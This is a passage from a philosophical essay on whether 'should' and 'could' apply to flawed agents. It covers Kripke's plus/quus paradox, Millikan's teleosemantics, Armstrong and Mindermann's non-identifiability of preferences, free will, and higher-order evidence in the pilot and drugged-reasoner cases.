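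Some norms have no such check. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets. Under one plan, every ticket pays £1 million. Under the other, ten tickets pay £5 million, 89 pay £1 million and one pays nothing. Many people prefer the safe plan. But if the 89 tickets that paid £1 million under both plans pay nothing under either, many of the same people switch to the plan with the £5 million prizes. Switching violates a standard axiom of decision theory, because the change affected both plans equally. Slovic and Tversky gave people the case for the axiom and the case against it. The participants found the case against at least as convincing and mostly kept to their choices. Counting tickets can't show that they were mistaken, since the dispute is about how much certainty is worth. Tomat reports that Gigerenzer and Thomas Sturm think research on how people reason can help determine the norms in some areas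 but not all. The lottery is a good candidate for an area where such research can help, because the considered judgements of imperfect people are most of the evidence available.

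## Since 1982: mistakes and alternatives in a causal system

The students who thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller made a mistake only if they meant "probable" in its mathematical sense. If they meant something else, such as how well a description suits her, their answers could have been right. To call an answer a mistake, we have to know what the person was trying to do. In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what fact about a person could determine what that was. If there is no such fact, we can describe what people do but can't call any of it wrong, and the 2007 commenter's claim C is correct, though for a reason the comment did not give.

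### Plus and quus

Kripke drew his argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Suppose Marta has only ever added numbers below 57. When someone asks her to add 68 and 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that until now she has used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus. Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. (If Marta had added larger numbers, the sceptic could replace 57 with a larger one.) All her past answers fit both functions, and if she meant quus, she should now say 5.

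She might reply that she once gave herself a general instruction, to count out two heaps and then count them together. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count", and any further instruction she offers will need interpreting too.

A more promising reply is that she was disposed to say 125 all along, whether or not anyone asked. Claim C allows this kind of fact, since it concerns only what a causal system would do. Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) reports Kripke's two main reasons for rejecting this reply. First, addition applies to numbers of any size, and some are too large for anyone to grasp, so nobody has a disposition to add them. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. After three glasses of wine, Marta is disposed to say that a bill of £104 comes to £94. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she means an odd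 function that gives 94 for those prices, and her answer is correct. Her readiness to correct herself doesn't help, because people sometimes "correct" right answers to wrong ones. Kripke requires that, whatever she is disposed to do, "there is a unique thing that I should do", and a list of dispositions does not provide this.

The answer Marta would give in ideal conditions, sober and with unlimited time and memory, can't be what makes £104 the right total. Kripke argued that we have no idea what someone would say if her brain were enlarged enough to hold any number. She might go mad. To exclude that, we have to stipulate that Marta could still carry out her intention to add, but the sceptic doubts that she has that intention. We need to know what she is trying to do before we can say which changes would improve her.

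Machines raise the same problem. Suppose someone drops a calculator, and afterwards it shows 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. We call it broken because its makers intended it to add. If another firm had built an identical device to calculate quus, it would be working correctly. Kripke inferred that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on its designer's intentions as well as its physical state. We can't judge Marta's mistakes this way because she has no designer.

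Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about Marta on her own makes it true that she means plus. He argues instead that people are entitled to say she does when, roughly, her answers agree with theirs often enough. This describes how a teacher decides that a child has learnt to add. It is less helpful when most people share an error, as they did in some of the experiments on reasoning.

### What a mechanism is for

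Ruth Millikan thinks there is a fact about what Marta means. In her view, meaning to follow a rule is having the purpose of following it, and a mistake is a failure to achieve that purpose. Some purposes are explicit, as when Marta tells herself to carry the tens. But explicit instructions have to be interpreted, so they must ultimately depend on purposes that nobody has put into words. Millikan argues that these are biological purposes, like the heart's. A mechanism's biological purposes are the past effects that explain why mechanisms of its kind spread.

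Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers and darts after passing females. His simple rule is to turn through an angle equal to the angle of the target's image on his retina, minus about a tenth of the image's angular speed, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 30 degrees off centre and moving outwards at 100 degrees a second, he turns 30 − 10 − 180 = −160 degrees, or 160 degrees to the other side. He then accelerates in a straight line, which brings him to a female because females are all about the same size and fly at about 8 metres a second.

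The fly almost certainly has no inner statement of this rule. He also sets off after pebbles, midges and distant birds, and only rarely after a female. Suppose 98 of his 100 chases are after the wrong things. The mechanism spread because of the few chases that brought males and females together, so we can say that it failed 98 times, whereas if we went only by what he does, we would call him a pebble-chaser.

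The fly can go wrong in two ways. If he chases a pebble and turns exactly as the rule requires, he has followed the rule but not achieved its purpose. If he turns only 120 degrees because of a damaged wing muscle when the rule requires 160, he has broken the rule, even if he runs into a female by luck. In the first case, he is like a bounded agent doing as well as its equipment allows.

Marta's ancestors did not leave more children because they could add up restaurant bills, but Millikan argues that learning can produce new biological purposes. A newly hatched chick does not know which animal is its mother, but it imprints on her and then follows her. Evolution explains the chick's ability to imprint, and following this particular hen is part of what that ability is for. Similarly, Marta's competence at addition gets its purpose through learning capacities that evolution shaped.

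### Three difficulties with functions

A version of the sceptic's trick can be applied to flies. Notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a "quoverfly" rule, which matches the hoverfly's rule except that the fly must destroy itself if the image moves at a speed within a small range that has never occurred. Every successful chase in history fits both rules. Millikan replies that matching the quoverfly rule is not why the fly's ancestors caught females. The self-destruction clause contributed nothing to their success, so it is not part of what evolution selected the mechanism to do.

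This reply assumes that some generalisations explain events while others merely fit them. Scientists rely on that distinction everywhere, so a sceptic who rejects it must give up much more than "should". But the distinction does not always pick out a single function. Jerry Fodor raised the case of a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies. Evolution might have selected the frog's visual system for detecting flies, food, or small dark moving things. Millikan chooses food, because frogs survived by swallowing something nourishing. Karen Neander chose small dark moving things, because those are what the system can respond to. On Millikan's view, the visual system of the toad that filled itself with metal pellets made a mistake every time, whereas on Neander's it worked perfectly and the problem arose later, in the stomach. Selection can therefore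 show that something went wrong without showing exactly what. It is harder still to see how selection could distinguish addition from a function that differs only for numbers nobody will ever meet.

Another difficulty concerns creatures with no history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and starts writing philosophy. Evolution did not produce its heart or brain, so on Millikan's theory neither has a biological purpose. If the copy then says that 68 plus 57 is 5, Millikan has to deny that it has made a mistake. She accepts this, because her theory is about what purposes are in the actual world, and actual creatures have histories. Similarly, a chemist who says that water is H₂O need not worry about an imaginary liquid that looks just like water.

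Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it now contributes to the whole. This would avoid the problem, because the copy's heart would then have the function of pumping blood. But a heart that has stopped contributes nothing, so it is hard to say that it still has that function and is failing to perform it. An account of mistakes needs to explain how a thing can have a purpose it does not achieve, and the thing's history provides that explanation. Millikan's position therefore seems better than Cummins's, despite its odd verdict on the swamp creature.

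The third difficulty is that a function may not give anyone a reason to act. Evolution probably gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to high-energy food when food was scarce, but that doesn't mean a man with plenty to eat should have more cake. Millikan can answer that she set out to explain how behaviour can fall short of a standard, not why anyone should care. She can add that a person's own plans are among the purposes that learning produces, and that they may conflict with the purposes of the mechanisms that produced them. Both answers are fair, but they leave functions supporting only grading, as when a doctor says that a heart should be beating faster. To advise the man about cake, we also need to know which of his purposes count.

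### Cake and salad

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of the man's behaviour would not be enough for us to work out what he wants. They were writing about machines that try to learn what people want by observing them, but their argument applies to any observer.

One model represents a person with three objects: a policy, a reward function and a planner. The policy specifies what he would do in every situation. The reward function represents his goals by giving each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1. The planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it represents all of his rationality and irrationality. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if applying the planner to the reward function produces his actual policy.

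Suppose there is only one situation, in which the man chooses between cake and salad, and he takes the cake. Here are four compatible pairs.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | He wants cake and gets it |
| Take the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | He wants to avoid cake and always does the opposite of what he wants |
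| Take the cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | He wants nothing |
| Take the sweeter option when tired, otherwise the one with the higher reward (he is tired) | 0 | 1 | He wants salad but gives in |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate, because one can construct them mechanically from any policy. The first looks sensible for a single lunch, but applied to a whole life it implies that the man is perfectly rational and wanted to do everything he ever did, including setting out too late for his train. The fourth pair is closest to how his friends might describe him, but nothing in his behaviour favours it over the others.

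Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores rewards and produces that policy. More observation cannot help, because this holds even if the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation. Asking him doesn't help either. If he says "I wish I'd had the salad", that is more behaviour, and each kind of degenerate pair can explain it. For example, the first could include a reward for saying so.

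If an observer has to order the man's lunch without knowing what he prefers, she may choose badly. Cake might be worth −1 to him and salad 1, or the other way round. Whichever she orders, he may lose 2 points, the largest possible loss. If she tosses a coin to decide, his expected loss is 1 point in both cases, and no method does better in the worst case. This illustrates a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work. Without further assumptions, the worst-case expected loss is always at least half the largest possible loss.

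### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists can choose among theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has a million symbols. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function yields the policy and takes only a few extra symbols, so the program for a compatible pair can't be much shorter than a million symbols. But a few extra symbols are also enough to build each degenerate pair from the policy, so the degenerate pairs are all close to the minimum complexity.

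A similar argument applies to the pair that friends would accept. We can reverse every reward and also make the planner pursue the opposite of its rewards. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is unchanged, and the program hardly gets longer. Describing a man as loving his children is therefore about as complex as describing him as hating them but being hopeless at acting on his hatred.

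Armstrong and Mindermann's last step is to conjecture that the pair we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this partly by pointing out how much detail about biases a reasonable pair must contain. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of every such effect. Choosing a pair also involves judgements that vary between cultures, and even within one person. In the Slovic and Tversky study, for instance, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational.

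Critics reply that this shows the reasonable pair is complex, but doesn't show that it is more complex than the policy. Human behaviour is also very complicated, and the shortest way to generate it may be to specify people's actual goals and biases. If so, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they would contain it. The critics add that the argument would also undermine physics. A physicist could put every event in history into the laws and leave the initial conditions blank, but nobody thinks this makes the search for the laws of nature hopeless.

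Defenders answer that physicists want to predict events, and here we can already predict everything the man will do. This answer is incomplete because physicists also want to know what would have happened in other conditions, and for that they need to separate laws from conditions. The critics seem right that the conjecture is not yet well supported, but they have less to say about the reversed pair. Even if the description of the man as a loving father comes out simplest, it is shorter by only a few symbols, and a different programming language might remove that difference, so it is a poor reason to believe that he loves his children.

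### Assumptions about goals and flaws

Armstrong and Mindermann say we need "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Observation alone cannot justify these beliefs. They compare this to David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows only from premises about what is. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share many such assumptions already.

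Looking inside the agent may reduce the number we need. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only a pair of tens could beat. Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, think from his manner that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by losing. A printout of her reasoning might show which. She wants the money if it shows her estimating her chance of winning from the cards and calling when the chance is high, and she wants to flatter Bob if it shows her estimating the chance from his behaviour and calling when it is low.

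But the printout is informative only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" stands for Alice's chance of winning, and whether it does is Kripke's problem again. Millikan's theory could supply this assumption by explaining what that part of her brain is for. It could not supply all the assumptions needed, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

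Their result looks like a precise version of the commenter's remark that all we can rigorously say of flawed agents is "that they do what they do". The remark is correct if we start from behaviour and make no normative assumptions, but then we cannot say that the agents are flawed either, since the first pair in the table describes every one of them as flawless. The commenter assumes that people are flawed and concludes that there is no room for "should". But anyone who can justify calling people flawed already has some normative standard, and that leaves some room for "should".

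Later researchers have looked at how strong the assumptions must be. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) accepts that we must assume something about an agent to infer anything useful from its behaviour, but adds that we need not assume it is perfectly optimal. A researcher can specify some of the agent's features as a standard and infer others from what it does. A limited agent may be able to meet that standard, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to do without ideal reasoners.

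Knowing what kind of flaw someone has may still leave their goals unclear. Suppose the man gives tomorrow's benefits only half the weight of today's. Cake is worth 10 to him today, and the salad would bring a benefit of *v* tomorrow. He takes the cake, which shows only that *v* is below 20. An adviser who gives tomorrow full weight should recommend salad if *v* is 15 and cake if it is 5. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that a similar ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the agent's whole policy, not just one choice. It covers both naive agents, who expect to stick to today's plans, and sophisticated ones, who foresee that they will change their minds. The results suggest that the ambiguity matters most when an adviser wants to weigh the future differently from the person she is advising. *Partial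 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that adding prior knowledge about the person's goals leaves its analysis of such ambiguities largely unchanged.

Even a perfect agent's behaviour does not fully reveal its goals. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that without further assumptions, behaviour reveals an expert's rewards only up to adjustments that leave the best policy unchanged. For example, suppose a walker gains 5 points on entering any park and loses 5 on leaving. These points cancel out on any walk from home to the station, so we cannot infer them from her choice of route. This doesn't matter if we only want to recommend a route. Goals are also hard to infer because behaviour depends on beliefs. The man might have taken the cake because he thought the salad was mouldy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from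 Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour determines an agent's model of the world, and what the remaining uncertainty implies for its actions in new situations.

### The conditional analysis of "could"

The commenter also argued that there is no room "even for 'could'" once we treat agents as causal systems. This matters because Marta counts as irrational, and not merely bounded, only if she could have done better with what she had.

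Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version of the worry. Suppose determinism is true, so that the laws of nature and the state of the world before Marta's birth together imply everything she does. She has no control over the laws or over what happened before she was born. So, he argued, she has no control over what follows from them, including her saying "£94". Philosophers who agree that determinism rules out free will are called incompatibilists, and their opponents are called compatibilists. Physics may not be deterministic, but if a random event in her brain caused the slip, it was no more up to her.

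G. E. Moore had suggested a compatibilist answer in his book *Ethics* (1912). He pointed out a clear difference between two things he didn't do one morning. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes, but he could not have run two miles in five. Determinism does not abolish that difference, so there must be a sense of "could" that is compatible with determinism. Moore suggested that "he could have done it" often means that he would have done it if he had chosen to. This may be true even if everything, including his choice, had a cause.

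The obvious objection is that the person may have been unable to choose differently. Keith Lehrer described someone with such a horror of blood that he cannot bring himself to take a red sweet from a bowl. If he chose to take one, he would take it, since nothing is wrong with his hand. Moore's analysis therefore implies that he could have taken one, which seems false. Requiring that he also could have chosen differently doesn't help if we analyse that as "he would have chosen differently if he had chosen to", because he may have been unable to make that prior choice too.

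Compatibilists can instead ask whether the person's choices respond to reasons. If Dora would go to the dentist when her toothache got bad enough, or when her sister offered to come with her, her dread is unlike the horror of the red sweets. People care about this difference, and it helps in deciding whether to offer advice or treatment. An incompatibilist will reply that these are claims about what Dora would do in situations other than the actual one. Her toothache was not that bad, her sister did not offer to come, and given exactly the past she had, she was going to stay at home.

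### Austin's putt

The conditional analysis also has trouble with people who try and fail. In "Ifs and Cans", a 1956 lecture, J. L. Austin imagined a golfer who misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. The golfer means that he could have holed it in the conditions as they were, not that he would have holed it on a smoother green. He also doesn't mean that he would have holed it if he had chosen to or had tried, because he did both.

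Austin also noticed that "I can if I choose" is an odd conditional. "The horse runs if you whip it" implies that if the horse isn't running, you have not whipped it, but "I can if I choose" does not imply that if I cannot, I have not chosen. It is more like "there are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", since the biscuits are there whether you want them or not.

The golfer is a clear example of a flawed agent. He missed by mistake, not because he lacked skill or wanted to miss. A compatibilist can read "he could have holed it" as a claim about his ability. If he holes 95 of every 100 putts of that length, he has that ability even though he misses five. Austin suggested that further putts could confirm that the golfer had been able to hole the one he missed.

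The incompatibilist can accept all this about golfers in general and still deny that the golfer could have holed this putt. If determinism is true, the ball was bound to miss, given the exact state of the grass and the golfer's nerves. Austin partly sympathized with this view, since he doubted that determinism was consistent with what people ordinarily say about abilities. The record of 95 in 100 shows which mistakes the golfer can usually avoid, which is what a coach needs to know, but it does not prove that this mistake was avoidable in the incompatibilist's sense.

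### Lewis on "can"

In a 1976 paper about time travel, David Lewis proposed that "can" means compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which. He said that he could speak Finnish and an ape could not, since he had the right sort of larynx and nervous system. But he also said that he could not speak Finnish, because he had never learnt it. Both statements about him are true, since the second takes more facts into account.

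This is very close to Kratzer's account of fixed circumstances, and it supports the same answer to the commenter. Someone who infers "agents could not do otherwise" from "agents are causal systems" has added facts that speakers normally leave out.

Incompatibilists can agree that "can" varies in this way and still insist that some facts always belong in the list when we hold people responsible. Nobody has ever been able to change the past or the laws of nature, so it seems artificial to leave them out. In 1981, Lewis agreed that if he had raised his hand at a moment when determinism implied that he would not, a law of nature would have been broken. But he claimed only the ability to do something that would require a small breach of law a little earlier, not the ability to break a law himself, as he would by throwing a stone faster than light. Philosophers still dispute whether that is enough,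 and Lewis arguably showed how to resist van Inwagen's argument without showing that anyone who accepts it is confused.

### Alternatives for agents

In *Decision theory presupposes free will*, Christian List (2024) tries to defend real alternatives without weakening what "could" means. He starts from the tree diagrams that economists use, in which each fork is a choice and each branch an option. Decision theory separates what is possible from what is rational. It picks out one path as the best, but the others must also be possible. If only one path were possible, recommending it would be useless, and recommending another would be telling people to do what they cannot. List argues that because we have good theories of how people should choose and do choose, we have reason to believe that they have alternatives. This reverses the commenter's reasoning, which went from the claim that causal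 systems have no alternatives to the conclusion that there is no "should".

List's earlier work explains how this could be true in a deterministic world. Suppose that four arrangements of particles would all count as Dora wondering whether to ring the dentist. Under the laws of physics, two of them lead to her ringing and the other two to her not ringing. Each arrangement has only one possible future. But if we describe Dora as an agent, with beliefs and desires, all four are the same state, and that state has two possible futures. List thinks this is the right description for explaining what people do, just as we need to talk about universities and economies although they appear in no physical theory.

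An incompatibilist will object that Dora is in one of the four arrangements, even if nobody knows which. Describing a sealed envelope as "an envelope with a card in it" does not change which card it contains. List can reply that his description does not result from ignorance, since an observer who knew every particle would still need it to understand Dora's reasons. This is a good argument that agents are real, but a weaker one that their alternatives are, because a university's existence does not conflict with anything in physics, whereas Dora's ability to ring at least appears to conflict with her particles' inability to do anything else.

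An assumption can also be necessary without being true. List quotes the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who thinks free will is an illusion, but one essential to rational decision-making. List replies that scientists normally treat as real whatever their best explanations require. This reply has some force for theories that explain how people vote or shop, but less for advice, because an adviser may only need Dora to consider both options.

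### Reachable options

About six months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay had prompted the 2007 comment, proposed an account of "could" that requires no more than this. *Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a simple planning program that begins with a starting state and a list of actions, and marks every state it finds a way to reach. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it marks Berkeley as reachable from San Jose. Once it has marked the goal, it has a plan. It can also rule states out. For example, if the squares of a board are coloured alternately, each domino must cover one square of each colour, so no sequence of moves can cover a board that has more squares of one colour than of the other.

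Yudkowsky suggests that people have a built-in planner of this sort, and that "I could" is how it feels when the planner has marked something as reachable. On this view, "I could do X" means "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". The planner must treat all its basic actions as available because it has to work out what would follow from each before choosing one. So a man can truly say that he could step off a cliff, even if the way his brain makes decisions makes it physically impossible that he will.

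A reader of *Possibility and Could-ness* suggested that people may be like a child who thinks she is playing a computer game that is running by itself. Others answered that the child's button presses have no effect on the game, whereas a person's deliberation usually causes her to act. Their answer seems right. If Dora stopped deliberating because the outcome was already determined, stopping would also affect whether she kept her tooth.

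The incompatibilist has a better objection, which is that Yudkowsky explains why people believe they could act differently without showing that the belief is true. Lehrer's man is also a problem for the words "if I wanted", because his planner may mark the red sweets as reachable although he will never be able to want one. A planner can also be wrong about skills. After three glasses of wine, Marta's may mark "add up the bill correctly in my head" as reachable when it isn't.

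Marta can test marks of the second kind by trying. If she has made mistakes on her last five bills, she should stop treating mental arithmetic as a basic action and plan to use her phone instead. This sense of "could" is enough for deliberation and advice, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame in van Inwagen's sense.

### Factual claims and norms

The commenter would give up "should" but keep factual claims about what agents do. In her essay "Is Requires Ought" (2019), Jessica Taylor argued that this cannot work, because every factual claim depends on at least one normative claim.

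I believe there is a plate on my desk because I can see it, and I trust my sight because I take my eyes and brain to be working as they should. If I began to doubt that, I could check my memories of how reliable my sight has been, but I would then be relying on my memory to work as it should. Similarly, a mathematician who says that somebody has proved a theorem relies on other mathematicians to have checked the proof as they ought to, and on herself to have read the symbols correctly. Taylor concluded that anyone who makes factual claims and can justify them must accept some norms of reasoning. She did not claim that we can derive every norm from facts, or that all the norms a reasoner depends on must be good.

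Critics pointed out that cats see plates without any views about how their eyes should work, and that a computer program can prove theorems in arithmetic without accepting any norms. Taylor replied that her argument concerns agents who can ask whether their beliefs are likely to be correct. The program cannot ask this, and a mathematician who relies on its output has to make sure that it is working properly. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis much narrower. The justification that a reflective person gives for her beliefs still depends on norms, but the facts about the plate and the cat's beliefs do not.

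Another objection is that these norms may only be claims about means and ends. "You ought to check the proof" might mean only that people who don't check proofs often end up believing false theorems. Taylor explained that by accepting an "ought" she meant something like having a target one tries to meet, as a thermostat has a target temperature. Such a target may not be a norm, and calling it an "ought" may make the conclusion sound more surprising than it is.

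Her argument works better against the 2007 comment than as a general theory. The commenter makes a claim about what we can "rigorously say" about flawed agents, and to speak rigorously is to reason as one should. If no flawed person's reasoning can meet or fall short of a standard, then the commenter's own reasoning cannot be rigorous, and we have no reason to accept its conclusion rather than the opposite. The commenter could avoid this by keeping norms for reasoning and giving up all others. But a person who agrees that she should recheck a proof because she often makes slips has already accepted advice meant for a flawed agent.

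## Since 2005: reasoning while doubting one's own reasoning

A person who rechecks a proof because she often makes slips still trusts herself to do the checking. The 2007 commenter doubted that flawed agents could do even this, claiming that nobody can choose soundly while assuming that their own choosing is unsound (Claim B). The commenter also claimed that a rule made for flawed agents does not correct them and misleads sound ones (Claim A). Philosophers had been discussing closely related questions since at least the 1980s, and in 2005 Andy Egan and Adam Elga asked how low an opinion of her own judgement a person can reasonably have.

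### Unreliable and reliably wrong

In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish unreliable faculties, which don't track the truth well, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to give wrong answers. A walker who learns that her compass needle spins at random should ignore it. If she learns that it always points south, she should treat the opposite direction as north, and the compass is then an excellent guide.

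She can treat other people like the second compass, but it is hard to see how she could treat herself that way. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) retells an example from Egan and Elga in which a geologist, Professor X, studies Professor Z's record and concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. This is reasonable until X discovers that she is Z. She should then change her mind about geology, but once she does, she no longer holds the views that the record discredited.

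Sometimes changing one's mind does not help. Suppose a scanner reads Marta's credence that a lamp in the next room is on. It switches the lamp on if her credence is below 0.5 and off otherwise. She knows how the scanner works, and she always knows her own credence. If her credence is 0.3, she can work out that the lamp is on, so her credence should be 1. But if it is 1, the lamp is off, so it should be 0, and if it is 0, the lamp is on again. No credence would fit her evidence. Philosophers call someone in this position an anti-expert about the lamp.

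Now suppose the scanner works only with probability *r*, and does the opposite when it fails. If Marta's credence is below 0.5, the lamp is on with probability *r*, so her credence is stable only if it equals *r*. If her credence is 0.5 or more, the lamp is on with probability 1 − *r*, so her credence is stable only if it equals 1 − *r*. Both solutions require *r* to be at most 0.5. When *r* is 0.4, she can settle on 0.4 or 0.6, but when *r* is 0.9, she can't settle on any credence.

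Egan and Elga prove more general limits on how far people can reasonably count themselves as mistaken about a subject. To see why there must be some limit, suppose a woman gives a credence of 0.9 to each of her ten answers in a quiz. If she is coherent, she expects one wrong answer on average. She therefore can't give more than one-sixth to the claim that six or more are wrong, because that alone would make her expect more than one mistake. If she thinks she is doing worse than this, she has to lower her confidence in the answers.

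These results assume that people know their own credences. Marta could coherently have a credence of 0.7 that the lamp is on and a credence of 0.7 that her credence about the lamp is below 0.5, but she would be badly mistaken about her own mind. Christensen doubts that even an ideal agent could be absolutely certain what her credences are, since she would need evidence that she never misreads them. He still accepts that a person who is coherent and knows her own credences well must have at least some minimum of respect for her own beliefs.

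### How much self-criticism is coherent

Christensen offers a counterexample to a principle several philosophers have accepted, that your credence in a claim, supposing that your credence in it is *n*, should be *n*. This principle implies that people must always approve of their own credences. But psychologists might tell Christensen that, like many people in his culture, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He should take this seriously, but even supposing it is true, the chance that he is the Messiah is surely below one in a million.

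He can coherently criticise that credence because he thinks it unlikely that he has it. The case is different if he knows he has it. Suppose he thinks that when his credence in a sunny day is 0.8, the chance of sun is only 0.6, and he is 90 per cent sure that his credence is 0.8. To be coherent, his credence in sun must be at least 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. It can be at most 0.64, because the remaining 10 per cent can add no more than 0.1. So if his credence really is 0.8, he has not corrected for his optimism as he thinks he should.

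Christensen adds that this has little to do with self-respect. If his wife's credence in sun happened to be close to his, and he knew hers but thought it too optimistic, he would be incoherent for the same reason. In both cases he disregards something he treats as evidence about the weather.

People often do disregard it. Elga (2005), in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, observes that most people think they are friendlier, better liked and better at driving than they are. Once they learn about this bias, they should lower their estimates, but they don't. Elga suggests they can ease the tension by switching between a reflective state of mind that corrects for the bias and an everyday one that does not. The quiz contestant and the over-optimistic driver can at least see which way to adjust. It is harder to know what to do when evidence of a flaw counts against a conclusion one seems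 to have proved.

### The pilot

A standard example is a pilot who wonders whether she can reach an airfield 500 kilometres away. She has 120 litres of fuel, flies at 200 kilometres an hour and burns 40 litres an hour. The flight will take two and a half hours and use 100 litres, so she concludes that she can reach it. Then she sees from the altimeter that she is at a height where pilots may lack oxygen, which damages their reasoning even though they feel perfectly well. Suppose that pilots at this height answer such questions correctly only 60 per cent of the time. It seems that her confidence should fall to about 60 per cent, and that she should not stake her life on her answer.

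Philosophers call what she has learnt higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. It is puzzling because the altimeter gives her no new information about the fuel. The figures still imply that she has enough, and if her brain is getting plenty of oxygen, she has understood them correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a similar conflict in an eyewitness who saw someone close up and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially about stressful events. It isn't obvious what could justify disregarding what the witness saw directly.

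The pilot might argue that she has enough fuel, just as she calculated, so her calculation was right, and so she is probably one of the lucky pilots whom the altitude has not affected. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, considers a similar argument from a man who has solved a simple logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee was drugged. The drug makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, without noticing any effect. He has seen videos of other subjects insisting that they must be immune because their absurd answers are plainly correct. It would be ridiculous for him to argue as they do, even if he is immune and his answer is right.

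Christensen explains this by saying that the man has to "bracket" his original reasons, at least to some extent. They are still conclusive, but he can't give them their full weight because he can't trust himself to weigh them correctly. This makes higher-order evidence unlike most evidence that undermines a belief. Suppose a juror is convinced by film of a man boasting about a murder. If she learns that he has an identical twin, the film no longer shows which brother is guilty, and she can give all her evidence its full weight and still doubt his guilt. If she learns instead that someone has drugged her, the film is still equally strong evidence, but she has to hold back from the conclusion it supports.

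The effect also depends on who is reasoning. A controller on the ground who has the same fuel figures, and knows how high the pilot is flying, has no reason to doubt his own arithmetic, so he should be confident that she has enough fuel. For the same reason, the pilot could have said before take-off that these figures would leave her with enough, even if she were short of oxygen when she read them. She knew then that she might later be right to doubt this conclusion, even though it was true.

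Philosophers disagree about how far the drugged man's confidence should fall. Christensen reports that some think it should be no more than 20 per cent, since the drug affects 80 per cent of people, while others think he should remain fully confident. A common proposal is to match one's credence to one's expected reliability, which gives the pilot's 0.6. The rule is sensible for her, but it requires a reliability figure for pilots in her condition, and people seldom have such exact information about themselves.

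### Even a perfect reasoner can have doubts

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, argues that these problems arise even for an ideal reasoner, who should not be certain of every logical truth. A reasoner may never make a mistake without knowing that she never does. Even if she has made none so far, she can't rule out making her first today. She may feel that she is thinking clearly, but so do many people who are not. So she can't be certain that she hasn't made a mistake in proving a theorem, and therefore she shouldn't be certain of the theorem.

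A defender of certainty could say that someone unsure of her general abilities can still be certain of a particular theorem because she has proved it. Christensen imagines her doing the same with 10,000 theorems. If she is certain of each one, and knows that she is, she must also be certain that she got all 10,000 right, which would take extraordinary ability or extraordinary luck. She has no reason to think she was that lucky, and she can't use the theorems to establish her ability. That would be like testing a fuel gauge by checking that its reading matches a belief she formed by reading it.

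The pilot could test her ability in a better way. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that if you do several proofs in your head and they all reach conclusions you already knew to be true on other grounds, you can reasonably infer that you are good at such proofs. This would raise her confidence but not make it complete. Schwarz also notes that an ideally rational agent doesn't need reasoning to learn more, because she already knows whatever follows from what she knows. Such an agent is no model for the pilot, who has to work out the answer and might get it wrong.

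Christensen infers that three attractive ideals can conflict: respecting logic by being coherent, proportioning beliefs to the evidence (including evidence about oneself), and making one's beliefs about the world fit one's beliefs about how reliably one formed them. If the pilot keeps full confidence in the sum, she either ignores the altimeter or holds a belief that she thinks she formed unreliably. If she lowers her confidence, she violates the laws of probability, because the figures allow only one answer. More memory or faster thinking would not remove the conflict.

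Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1987 that ideal agents are certain of their own coherence, mainly because he conceived of them as fully integrated and self-possessed. He also pointed out that a clever bookmaker could take money from an agent who lacked this certainty. An agent who is coherent but slightly doubts it will accept a bet that costs her a little if she is coherent and pays her well if she isn't, and she will lose. But the bookmaker wins only because he knows that she is coherent and she doesn't. Any bookmaker who knows the result of a race can do the same to someone who hasn't heard it, so losing this bet doesn't show that she is irrational. Christensen doesn't think that integration supports such certainty either, because certainty without enough evidence would be irrational.

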